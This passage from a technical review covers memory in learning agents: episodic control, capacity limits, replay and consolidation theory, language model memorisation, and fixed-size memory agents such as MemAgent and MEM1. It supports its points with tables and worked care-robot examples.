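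| Stored state | Squared distance | Kernel | Weight | Stored return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009 | 100 | 0.6250 | 10 | 6.25 |
| B | 0.019 | 50 | 0.3125 | 4 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.099 | 10 | 0.0625 | 20 | 1.25 |

The estimate for turning left is 8.75. If the other dictionary gives 9.5 for turning right, the robot turns right. A plain average of the three returns would be 11.3, which would make the robot turn left because of one good result in a rather different situation.

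The two parts of NEC learn at different speeds. A new entry can affect the agent's choices as soon as the agent writes it, while the network changes gradually through training on random samples of recent steps. The slow change is useful because it keeps old keys comparable with new ones.

### Early lead and later loss on Atari

Pritzel and colleagues tested NEC on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. DQN is the deep Q-learning method for video games, and prioritised replay is a version of it that trains more often on the most informative past steps.

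| Frames | Hours of play | NEC | Model-free episodic control | DQN | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 4 million | 19 | 36.0% | 26.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 46 | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 93 | 72.0% | 55.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 185 | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

After five hours of play, the two DQN agents were no better than random, while both episodic agents had made clear progress. Prioritised replay overtook NEC between 20 and 40 million frames. On mean score, which a few very high scores can dominate, it overtook NEC earlier. NEC led at 10 million frames, but at 20 million it scored 121.5% against 165.2% for prioritised replay. At 40 million, even plain DQN was slightly ahead of NEC, at 151.2% to 144.8%.

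Part of NEC's lead comes from how the agents handled rewards, not from memory. The DQN agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, which kept training stable but hid the difference between small and large rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man they mostly collected small items, while NEC went after the enemies, which are worth more. But NEC also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where all rewards are already within that range.

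Pritzel and colleagues attribute NEC's speed to the dictionaries, the 100-step returns and the learned keys, but they did not test each one separately. Model-free episodic control, which has neither the 100-step returns nor keys trained on rewards, still reached 12.8% after a million frames, so stored outcomes probably account for most of the early lead. NEC's other features seem to matter more later, because the gap between the two agents grew from about 4 points to 21.

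Later agents have done far better on Atari, but these results still show how much an agent gains from stored outcomes at each stage of learning.

### A network in place of general facts

NEC's general knowledge is in its network, not in memory entries such as "enemies are worth chasing". The network learns which screens to treat as alike, so one stored outcome can guide the agent in many similar situations. In the Room, a fact about laptops similarly covered several people.

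But the NEC experiments don't test whether storing a general fact is more useful than storing another event. The capacity budget applies only to the dictionaries, not to the network's parameters, and Pritzel and colleagues did not test a larger network with fewer entries. The network also doesn't choose actions on its own. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out that episodic control and its variants lack a second, slower system that evaluates actions in parallel. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) adds one by combining episodic control with habits that the agent learns gradually.

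NEC doesn't test working memory either. Its dictionaries carry over from one run to the next, and the agent looks up entries by their similarity to the current screen, not by what it has already done in this run. To remember that it had already visited Alice, the care robot would need another store.

### What happens with smaller dictionaries

Memory was hardly scarce early in training, because NEC could store 500,000 entries per action. It acts once every four frames, so it makes 2.5 million choices in 10 million frames, and in a game with six actions its dictionaries can hold 3 million entries. Agostinelli, Arulkumaran and colleagues tested much smaller dictionaries in *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means* (2019).

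They also tried a simple form of consolidation as an alternative to eviction. When a dictionary is full, the agent merges each new state into the most similar entry, which then holds the average key and the average return. If an entry stands for three states with an average return of 6 and the new return is 10, the merged entry has a return of 7. New entries eventually replace those that stop receiving new states.

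In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, NEC scored as follows after 20,000 steps:

| Entries per action | Evicting the least recently used | Merging similar states |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 161 ± 15 | 326 ± 31 |
| 150 | 246 ± 22 | 290 ± 24 |
| 1,000 | 220 ± 46 | 257 ± 46 |
| 10,000 | 309 ± 23 | 265 ± 25 |

With merging, 50 entries were about as good as 10,000 separate events, but larger dictionaries removed this advantage. With 10,000 entries per action, merging helped NEC in three of five Atari games. With 100,000, it still helped in Bowling and Pong, but NEC did better with separate events in the other three. In Q*bert, NEC scored 5,093 with separate events and 3,389 with merging. Agostinelli and colleagues suggest that merging can combine states that look alike but call for different actions.

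General facts in the Room had the same advantage at small capacities but lost it at large ones. However, those facts were statements the agent could use to answer a question, while a merged entry is an average outcome.

Keeping the most surprising outcomes worked badly here, although it helped the robot memory that Gorlo and colleagues tested. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, NEC with this rule stayed close to the minimum score of −500 at every memory size. This may be because early outcomes come from poor play and can remain surprising long after they stop being useful.

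The choice of keys also affects how much an agent can forget without performing worse. In *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022) had an agent search for a reward in four small grid worlds. When nearby places had similar keys, a memory with room for 60–70% of the places generally did slightly better than one with room for all of them. If a place had no entry of its own, the agent used a neighbour's, which made its route more direct.

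When keys carried no information about distance, any reduction in capacity hurt performance, and at 25% capacity the agent did little better than one that moved at random. At that capacity, performance also fell with keys that did carry distance information, in every layout except an open field. Moderate forgetting helped only when the agent evicted its oldest entries rather than random ones. Evicting the oldest tended to preserve entries for doorways and places near the reward.

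Changing how an agent retrieves memories can also reduce how much it needs to store. *Sequential memory improves sample and memory efficiency in Episodic Control* (Freire, Amil and Verschure, 2021) returns to Lengyel and Dayan's idea of storing whole sequences, and adds a preference for retrieving the next step of a sequence the agent has just used. In a maze, an agent with this preference and room for 125 sequences earned 1.2 times as much reward as an agent with room for 1,000 but no such preference. At equal capacity, the preference helped more when memory was small, multiplying reward by 2.5 with 125 sequences and by 1.5 with 1,000.

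### Episodic control in 2026

Researchers have since extended episodic control to robots with continuous movements, but *Learning From Failures* (2026) still describes efficient retrieval as a key bottleneck. Other recent work combines stored outcomes with the general knowledge already in a language model. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2026) reports that, in five text-based worlds, such an agent needed between a sixth and a half as much experience as the methods it was compared with.

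*MemRL* (2026) uses returns to estimate how useful each memory is. Each entry contains a past experience, the kind of task it suits and its estimated usefulness. After a task, the agent raises or lowers the estimates for the memories it had put in its prompt, depending on the reward. It also stores a summary of the new experience. The language model's parameters stay the same.

This avoids two problems from earlier designs. In RoomKG, an entry's recall count rose even when the answer was wrong, whereas an entry in *MemRL* loses value if using it leads to failure. *MemRL*'s estimates also move towards the average result, not the best one, so an entry doesn't keep a high value for ever after a single lucky success. But the agent adds an entry after every task, so under a fixed capacity budget it would need an eviction rule. It could base this rule on the learned values, though a new entry would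 need some protection until the agent had tried it.

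## The notebook-and-student model: how much experience to turn into general knowledge

NEC's dictionaries stored each outcome immediately, while its network changed slowly. Complementary learning systems theory proposes a similar division in the brain. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argue in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new events quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The neocortex changes a little with each replay and gradually learns what many events have in common. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus lose recent memories but keep much older ones.

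The theory explains why there should be two stores, but not how much of one should pass into the other. A 2023 mathematical model provides a rule for this, and in that model too much replay makes general knowledge worse.

### Why one network struggles with both jobs

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. McClelland and colleagues showed an effect of this by training a small network on facts about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly". The network came to represent similar things by similar internal patterns. When it then learned that a sparrow is a bird, it also gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do, because the sparrow's pattern resembled those of the robin and the canary.

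They next taught the network about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, learning took much longer but did almost no damage to what the network already knew.

The damage can be far worse when the facts have no shared structure. In a standard memory experiment, people learn one list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new words, such as "locomotive–banana". Afterward, they still recall more than half of the first list. A network that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested in 1989 had forgotten almost all of the first list before it got a single pair from the second list right.

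Giving each item a more distinct internal pattern reduces this interference, but then the network can apply little of what it knows about robins to the sparrow. McClelland and colleagues conclude that the two jobs need two systems. The fast system keeps events distinct and holds the penguin facts while the slow system learns them gradually, interspersed with other examples. An agent that stores events as separate entries already has the fast kind of system, since a new entry about penguins doesn't alter the one about robins.

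### Teacher, notebook and student

*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) turned this theory into a model with three parts. Suppose the care robot takes 100 readings each morning, such as temperature and sunshine, to predict how long Alice will spend in the garden.

- **The teacher** is the environment. It produces each day's result by the rule *y* = *w̄* · *x* + ε. Here *x* is the list of readings, *w̄* holds the true weight of each reading, and ε is noise, such as a phone call that keeps Alice indoors.
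- **The notebook** is the episodic memory. It stores a day after seeing it once, by linking it to a random pattern in which 100 of the notebook's 2,000 units are active.
- **The student** is the semantic memory. It predicts *ŷ* = *w* · *x*. All its weights start at zero, and it adjusts them slightly whenever the notebook replays the stored days.

Two measures describe how well the student is doing:

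recall error = average of (*y* − *ŷ*)² over the stored days

generalisation error = average of (*y* − *ŷ*)² over all the days the teacher could produce

The environment's predictability depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = *S*/*V*, where *S* is the variance of the part of *y* that follows from the readings and *V* is the variance of the noise. Sun and colleagues scale *S* and *V* to add up to 1. With an SNR of 4, the readings account for 80% of the variation in Alice's garden time, and with an SNR of 0.05 they account for less than 5%.

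The notebook recalls stored days accurately from the start but is nearly useless for new ones. With 100 readings, a new day is almost never close to any stored day, so even the best match is little help in predicting its result. If the stored day's result and the new day's result are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 2, twice the error from always predicting the average. NEC had less trouble with new states because its network learned which states to treat as alike.

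### How replay makes the student fit noise

The problem appears even when the student has only two readings, warmth and sunshine. Each actually adds 10 minutes per unit to Alice's time in the garden. On Monday both readings are 1.0 and she stays out for 20 minutes. On Tuesday warmth is 1.0 and sunshine is 0.9, so she would stay out for 19 minutes, but a phone call brings her in after 16.

The only weights that fit both days exactly are −20 for warmth and 40 for sunshine. With these weights the student recalls both days perfectly, but predicts that Alice will spend −20 minutes in the garden on a warm day with no sun, when the right answer is 10.

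A student that stops earlier does much better. It first learns from replay what the two days have in common, which brings the weights to about 9.5 and 9.0. Learning the difference between the days takes more than a thousand times as long because the readings barely differ, and during this slow stage the student builds the phone call into its weights.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved this kind of learning exactly for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. They split the readings into independent directions, such as "warmth and sunshine rising together" and "one rising without the other". For each direction, λ measures how much the stored days vary along it. After replay for a time *t*, the student has learned a fraction

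*f* = 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*/τ)

of what the stored days contain in that direction, where τ sets the speed of learning. If the student has as many weights as there are stored days, the errors for one direction are on average

recall error = (λ*S* + *V*)(1 − *f*)²

generalisation error = *S*(1 − *f*)² + (*V*/λ)*f*² + *V*

The overall errors are the averages over all directions. Recall error falls to zero as *f* approaches 1. The first term of the generalisation error is the part of the true rule that the student has not yet learned, which shrinks with replay. The second is noise that the student has fitted as if it were part of the rule, which grows with replay. The third is the noise in new days, which no student can predict.

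For an average direction, with λ = 1, the equations give:

| Fraction learned | Recall error | Generalisation error, SNR 4 | Generalisation error, SNR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.90 |

In the predictable environment, the student should stop after learning 80% of what the notebook replays. In the noisy one, it should stop at about 5%, which lowers its error by only 0.2%, so it would do almost as well by not learning at all. With no noise, the two errors are equal at every stage and replay never does harm.

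The best time to stop is

*t* = (τ/λ) ln(1 + λ × SNR)

which is 1.6τ for the predictable environment and 0.05τ for the noisy one.

Most of the danger comes from directions in which the stored days hardly vary, because the formula divides the noise by λ, which is small there. With λ = 0.05 and an SNR of 4, a student that learns everything has a generalisation error of 4.2, over four times that of a student that has learned nothing. Such directions are common when the number of examples equals the number of weights, because λ then ranges from 0 to 4, with many values near zero.

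Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 stored examples and 100 weights. With no noise, recall and generalisation both kept improving. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, generalisation improved and then got worse, and with a ratio of 0.05 any replay could be harmful.

Under the notebook-and-student proposal, replay should stop as soon as generalisation stops improving. What an agent can safely evict therefore depends on how predictable its environment is. In a predictable environment, the student eventually reproduces every stored event, so the notebook could drop them. In a noisy one, replay stops before the student can recall the events perfectly, so the full details remain only in the notebook, however long the agent has had to consolidate them.

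### Knowing when to stop

A real learner knows neither the SNR nor its own generalisation error, so it has to estimate one of them. The simplest way is to hold back 10% to 20% of the stored examples from replay, test the student on them, and stop replay when the student's error on them starts to rise. The learner can also estimate the SNR from the statistics of the stored examples, or from how quickly the student improves at first, because the student learns predictable relationships faster. Sun and colleagues think the brain is unlikely to set examples aside this way, and expect it to use rougher methods.

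The notebook is most useful when the number of stored examples is close to the number of weights in the student, which is also where unlimited replay does the most harm. With much less experience, or much more noise, there is little for the student to learn. With much more experience, the student can learn from each day as it comes and doesn't need replay. Advani and Saxe found that training too long did less harm to networks smaller or larger than the critical size, where the number of weights is close to the number of examples.

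Noise in this model includes anything the student can't observe or represent. If Alice goes outside whenever her daughter visits, and the robot can't detect visitors, the visits have the same effect as random phone calls. An agent that sees only one room at a time will therefore find its environment less predictable than it is, and should probably consolidate less than an agent that sees everything.

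Under Sun and colleagues' theory, how far a relationship should pass into general knowledge depends on how predictable it is, not how often the agent meets it. A false claim that an agent hears every day should do so less than a rare claim from a reliable source. Even an arbitrary fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", can be perfectly predictable. In the Room, by contrast, a fact gained strength every time the agent stored it, whether or not it was true.

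A single experience can also contain both kinds of relationship. Sun and colleagues describe a girl's day at a lake with her father. She can usefully learn as general knowledge that fresh strawberries taste sweet. The strawberries also matched the colour of her father's shirt, but this is a coincidence and belongs only in her memory of the day.

The equations are proved for large linear networks with random, bell-curve inputs. Sun and colleagues got similar learning curves in simulations when they replaced the noisy teacher with a nonlinear one, or when the student received only part of the teacher's input. The link to the brain is a hypothesis that could explain why damage to the hippocampus destroys some old memories and spares others, but Sun and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of most real experiences.

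### Semantic memory as a compressor

In the notebook-and-student model, events help build general knowledge. General knowledge can also help store events in less space. In *Optimal forgetting*, Nagy, Török and Orbán treat semantic memory as a compressor that uses knowledge about the world to select which details of an event to keep.

Their starting point is rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses information. The rate *R* is the number of bits the memory spends on each event, and the distortion *D* is the average error in what it gives back. The best compressor has the lowest distortion possible at a given rate. It can find this by minimising

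*D* + β*R*

where β is the price of a bit. A high price leads to short, inaccurate memories.

Suppose Alice takes her pills at around eight each morning, with times that follow a bell curve of variance σ². If the robot measures distortion by squared error, a standard result is that the lowest possible distortion with R bits per morning is σ²/4ᴿ. One morning she takes them at 9:20, 80 minutes late. With two bits per morning, the best compressor recalls this as 9:15 on average. With one bit the average is 9:00, with half a bit it is 8:40, and with no bits it is 8:00. The compressor can use an average of half a bit per morning by coding many mornings together.

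The robot fills in what it didn't store with its best guess, the typical time, so its memory drifts towards that time. This keeps the average error over many mornings as low as possible, but the errors are largest on unusual mornings. If the robot stores zero bits about the event, it knows only the general fact that Alice takes her pills at eight, and it can't check whether she left enough time between doses.

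Nagy, Török and Orbán applied the idea to chess. In a well-known type of experiment, people look at a chess position for less than ten seconds and then try to rebuild it. The positions come from real games or from shuffling the pieces. Each of the 64 squares is in one of 13 states, so a position would take about 237 bits if every arrangement were equally likely. Someone who knows which positions arise in real games can store a real position in fewer bits, but this knowledge doesn't help with shuffled pieces.

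To model this, they trained a neural network on real games to compress each position into 64 numbers and then reconstruct it. More training represented more chess experience. The theory predicts that experience should improve memory for real positions much more than for shuffled ones, and the model accounts for the effects of expertise in the human experiments. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* links stronger compression to more false alarms in memory for pictures, where people mistake a similar picture for one they have already seen.

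This kind of compression assumes that the regularities of the world are known and never change, so it treats surprising events as unimportant. *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) sets out to address this weakness. Suppose Alice's doctor moves her pills to 9:20. If the robot uses one bit to store each morning and keeps compressing with the old routine, its records will average 9:00, which weakens the evidence that its knowledge is out of date.

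In the solution they propose, as *GENESIS* (2025) describes it, semantic memory learns the statistics while episodic memory preserves surprising experiences in a fairly raw form. The care robot would keep the exact time when Alice first takes her pills late. Sun and colleagues would also leave that morning in the notebook, but their reason is that a chance event would mislead the student. After one late morning, the robot can't tell whether the delay is chance or a new routine. Keeping the event unchanged lets it decide once it has seen more mornings.

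### What a network of fixed size memorises

Researchers can use language models to measure what happens when experience outgrows the space for storing it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size. They first had to separate memorisation from generalisation, because a model that answers a sum correctly may have worked it out without having seen it.

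They measured both by compression. A model that gives a text a probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so the better it predicts the text, the shorter the code. Their measure of memorisation is

memorised bits = code length with a reference model − code length with both models

The reference model represents general knowledge of the language, and the other is the tested model. In practice, the second code length uses whichever model predicts the text better. If a sentence from the training data takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 15 with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 25 bits about it. If it takes 15 bits with both, the tested model has memorised nothing specific to that sentence. With real text, the result depends on the choice of reference model, so the split is an estimate.

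Morris and colleagues measured total capacity using random sequences, which contain no regularities to learn. Each had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The amount a model memorised grew with the dataset and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for around 36,000 sequences.

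Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter across all model sizes when each parameter was stored in 16 bits, and 3.83 when it was stored in 32. Doubling the storage therefore raised capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights. They also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to small models memorising random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In both cases, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

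Real text has regularities that the models could learn instead of memorising each passage. While the dataset was small, they stored a great deal about individual passages. Once the dataset exceeded their capacity, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. A model trained on a very small dataset could always complete a training passage from its first 32 tokens. A model trained on a large dataset completed training passages about as often as passages it had never seen, which suggests that it was using general knowledge.

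Predictions of new text got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data no longer fitted. Researchers call this double descent. Advani and Saxe proved that linear networks have a similar peak in error where the number of examples equals the number of weights, and Sun and colleagues' student overfits most at the same point. For language models, the evidence for the peak is empirical. Morris and colleagues offer one theory of why it occurs, which is that a model unable to store passages separately has to save space by sharing information between them.

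Their experiments support the idea that limited space can push a network towards general knowledge. The experiments varied the amount of data, not the length of training, so they don't test when replay should stop. The models also had no notebook, so any detail the weights could no longer hold was lost.

### Applying the results to an agent's memory

Agents that write their general facts as text have no λ or replay time, so for them the stopping rule is only an analogy. Holding examples back is easier to transfer. An agent, or a language model that extracts facts for it, could form a fact from some of its stored events and check it against the others. In the Room, the agent stored "kitchen" as the general location of trains. A second train somewhere else would have cast doubt on that fact, provided the agent had kept the sighting as an event.

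The model also leaves out the space the notebook takes up. A network of its kind with 2,000 units has about 4 million internal connections, compared with the student's 100 weights. Sun and colleagues kept the notebook well below its capacity so that it rarely made mistakes. The formula for splitting entries between events and facts includes space but leaves out the possibility that replay could spoil a fact.

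An agent with a tight budget may have good reason to consolidate more than is best for generalisation, because it will soon have to evict the events. In the predictable environment, learning 100% instead of 80% raises the generalisation error only from 0.36 to 0.40 and removes the remaining recall error. That could be worthwhile if the agent expects questions about past days. In the noisy environment, full recall would almost double the generalisation error, so the agent would do better to give the events more space or accept that it will forget them.

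## MemAgent: a working memory of fixed length

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reading very long texts. A language model reads one chunk at a time and rewrites a short memory after each one. The memory never grows, and the model can't go back to an earlier chunk. MemAgent has no equivalent of the notebook in the notebook-and-student model, which keeps every event for the student to learn from. It also has no second store from which to restore lost information, whereas Soar can restore a fact it has dropped from working memory.

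The method works on texts of millions of tokens, but only because the model knows the question before it starts reading.

### Reading one chunk at a time

The model works within a window of 8,192 tokens, most of which has a fixed use:

| Part of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Question | 1,024 |
| Current chunk of text | 5,000 |
| Memory so far | 1,024 |
| Model's output | 1,024 |

The output replaces the old memory. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the memory alone. A text of 3.5 million tokens takes 700 rewrites. Each rewrite takes about the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in a standard model that reads everything at once, it grows with the square of the length.

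In one example, the question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk mentions Ghost, a songwriting team based in New York City, and the model records this as possibly useful. The second chunk contains nothing relevant. The third names the director, Adriana Trigiani, and places her in Greenwich Village. The model adds this to its memory, keeps the unneeded note about Ghost, and makes no further changes.

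### Training the model to rewrite

An ordinary language model can follow this procedure without extra training, but its accuracy falls substantially as texts get longer. Yu and colleagues therefore train the model with reinforcement learning. They reward only the final answer, so the training method must assign credit for it among the rewrites.

The model makes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is this reward minus the group's average. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes every rewrite in a successful attempt more likely and every rewrite in a failed one less likely. This sometimes penalises a good rewrite because of a later mistake, but over many attempts, rewrites that keep the right facts lead to success more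 often.

The first stage of training used 32,768 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues hid the relevant paragraphs among unrelated ones in texts of about 32,000 tokens and removed questions that the model could answer without the text. A second stage used texts of up to 60,000 tokens.

### Accuracy from thousands to millions of tokens

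The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Qwen2.5-14B-1M is a model built to read up to a million tokens at once. The search method gives an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model the eight passages most similar to the question.

| Length of text | MemAgent, 14B | MemAgent, 7B | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 60.2 | 78.1 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 |
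| 896,000 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| 1.75 million | 78.9 | 77.3 | – | 70.3 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | 71.9 | – | 64.8 |

The longest text is almost 60 times as long as any in training, yet MemAgent lost only nine points. The million-token model's collapse is less informative now, because newer models use long inputs better. On *GACC-Bench* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered nearly every question when it had the whole source.

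The larger MemAgent model beat search, a stronger baseline, at nine of the ten lengths tested. But each score comes from 128 questions and has a standard error of about 3.5 points or more, so the lead at any one length could be due to chance. Search also requires storing the whole text, while MemAgent carries only 1,024 tokens from one chunk to the next.

When Yu and colleagues increased the larger model's memory to 4,096 tokens and shortened the chunks to keep the total constant, its average on a set of shorter reading tasks fell from 51.0 to 48.5. Shorter chunks mean more rewrites, and each rewrite can lose information. The facts needed for one question take up only a few lines, so memory size was probably not the limit.

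The memory can still run out of space if the model fills it with irrelevant notes. One question asked for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. By chunk 60, the memory held many irrelevant notes. At chunk 289, the model read and noted that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. At the next chunk, it put this fact at the end of a full memory, where the length limit cut it off. The model later summarised its notes and had room at chunk 433 to record that Warrier had worked for Tata, but the note about Mumbai was gone. Until chunk 433, nothing in its notes showed that Tata was the company in question. So even a model that knows the question can't always tell which facts it will need.

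### MEM1: a constant-size state for an agent that acts

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches for information over many turns. At each turn, the agent writes an internal state that combines its notes with its reasoning, then either searches or answers. Once the agent has written the next state, the system deletes the previous state, search and results. Training rewards only correct answers, but the agent has to learn to take notes because the system deletes everything else.

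Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that combined two questions, then tested it on up to sixteen:

| Questions in the task | MEM1: right answers | MEM1: peak tokens | Qwen2.5-14B: right answers | Qwen2.5-14B: peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 640 | 0.73 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 801 | 1.55 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1,040 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

With sixteen questions, MEM1 gave over three times as many correct answers as the larger model and used about a quarter of the tokens. But it answered only 0.1 more questions correctly than it did with eight. It may have run out of room for notes, or out of turns. Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 20 turns in the harder tasks, but sixteen questions that each need two searches would take 32 turns.

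MEM1 also sees all its questions at the start, and they stay in its prompt throughout.

### When the question comes afterwards

Suppose the care robot checks every morning whether each of 1,000 residents has taken their pills. In the evening, a nurse asks about one resident chosen at random. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and no answer helps predict another, how much memory does the robot need?

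*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls this the index problem and describes it using two people. Alice has *n* bits and sends one message to Bob, who must give the value of bit *i*. Alice doesn't know *i*. The robot's memory corresponds to the message, because it is the only information carried from morning to evening. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses the same step to prove limits on programs that read their input once.

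If the robot may be wrong with probability δ, it needs at least

(1 − *H*(δ)) × *n* bits

where *H* is the binary entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer:

*H*(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

The proof in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) starts with one bit of uncertainty about each answer, before the robot looks at its memory. If the robot can then answer with error δ, at most *H*(δ) bits of uncertainty remain, so the memory must contain at least 1 − *H*(δ) bits of information about that resident. The residents are independent, so these amounts add up, and their total can't exceed the memory's *m* bits.

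For 1,000 residents, the minimum is:

| Accuracy | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 75% | 189 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 99% | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A robot that stored some answers exactly and guessed the rest would need 800 bits for 90% accuracy. A code that spreads small errors over all the residents can bring this closer to 531 bits.

If the nurse asks about Alice before the round begins, the robot needs only one bit to store a perfect answer. It also has to remember whom she asked about, which takes about ten bits if there are 1,000 residents. MemAgent holds the question in a separate part of its window, so the question doesn't take up space in its memory.

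The same bound limits how well MemAgent can answer arbitrary questions. With a vocabulary of 150,000, its 1,024-token memory can hold at most about 17,600 bits. If each token in a text of 3.5 million tokens added just one independent bit, MemAgent could answer a random yes-or-no question about those bits correctly only 54% of the time, even with a perfect code.

### Why regular data need less memory

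Real observations are usually more predictable than this. If nine in ten residents take their pills, the robot can be right 90% of the time by always saying "yes", without remembering anything about the morning. When a share *p* of the answers are "yes", each has only *H*(*p*) bits of uncertainty, so the minimum falls to (*H*(*p*) − *H*(δ)) × *n*. With *p* = 0.9, 99% accuracy takes 388 bits instead of 919. An agent in the Room saved space in a similar way, by storing a typical place and the exceptions to it.

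Correlations between the answers save even more memory. If the nurse on each of 20 floors gives pills either to everyone on that floor or to no one, 20 bits are enough to answer all 1,000 questions.

Some regular processes can be predicted with very little memory. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study a source that moves at random among hidden states, where every move is possible and the probabilities are known. A memory of order log(1/ε) bits is enough to answer any question about the source's future to accuracy ε, however far ahead, so halving the error takes only a constant number of extra bits. Old information about the source gradually stops mattering, and the memory's rounding errors fade with it.

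But an agent that keeps rewriting its memory has to store what later rewrites will need as well as the current answer. The number of days on which Alice took her pills in the last 30 fits in five bits. To update that number, the robot also has to know whether she took them on the day that drops out of the 30-day window. Feng and Meng prove that when each input bit is a noisy copy of the one *n* steps earlier, tracking such a count closely takes a number of bits of memory roughly proportional to *n*, although the count itself fits in about log *n* bits.

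### Tests with questions revealed after reading

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) tested MemAgent by giving it a description of the task and showing it the questions only after it had read all the chunks. On HotpotQA texts of about 9,700 tokens, with 17 questions each, MemAgent scored 0.140, MEM1 scored 0.083, and a model with the whole text in its context window scored 0.852. In Yu and colleagues' tests, where MemAgent had the question in advance, it answered about 80% of HotpotQA questions correctly on texts of similar length.

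Missing information can't explain the whole drop. MemAgent was trained only with the question provided, so it had never learned to take notes for unknown questions. Its memory averaged 760 tokens, less than the 1,024 in its original design. A model trained to take notes before seeing the question would probably do better with the same amount of memory.

Wang and colleagues did train their own agent, Mem-α, for this condition. It keeps a summary of up to 512 tokens and separate lists of facts and events. It scored 0.832, but its memory averaged 8,700 tokens, about 90% of the length of the text, so it had discarded very little.

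The gap was similar on MemoryAgentBench, whose texts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. MemAgent averaged 0.198 with 920 tokens of memory, and MEM1 averaged 0.071 with 210. Mem-α reached 0.592 but used 129,000 tokens. In *Fine-Mem*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) list the same scores for MemAgent and MEM1. They argue that both designs suit working memory but scale poorly to long-term storage. Their own agent, which was trained on questions about each chunk, scored 0.664 with 148,000 tokens. Because the agents did not have equal amounts of memory in any of these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better choices about what to keep.

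The tests also varied in how much regularity the agent could use. In two of them, it read labelled examples and later had to label new ones, so a short rule could cover many questions:

| Test | Tokens in text | Tokens in MemAgent's memory | Whole text | MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from HotpotQA | 9,700 | 760 | 0.852 | 0.140 |
| Examples in 68 categories | 6,100 | 990 | 0.708 | 0.290 |
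| Examples in 6 categories | 3,900 | 1,240 | 0.623 | 0.562 |

With six categories, MemAgent scored close to the model that had the whole text. This fits the theory, but the memory was also larger relative to the text. On a 124,000-token version, MemAgent's score fell to 0.370.

An agent often knows its general purpose but not the exact questions it will have to answer. *GACC-Bench* tests this situation by having models compress a text for a stated goal and then asking several questions related to that goal. The compressed text was more likely to support a correct answer to a single question than correct answers to all the questions for a goal. Larger budgets generally improved accuracy, but it stayed well below the accuracy achieved with the full text.

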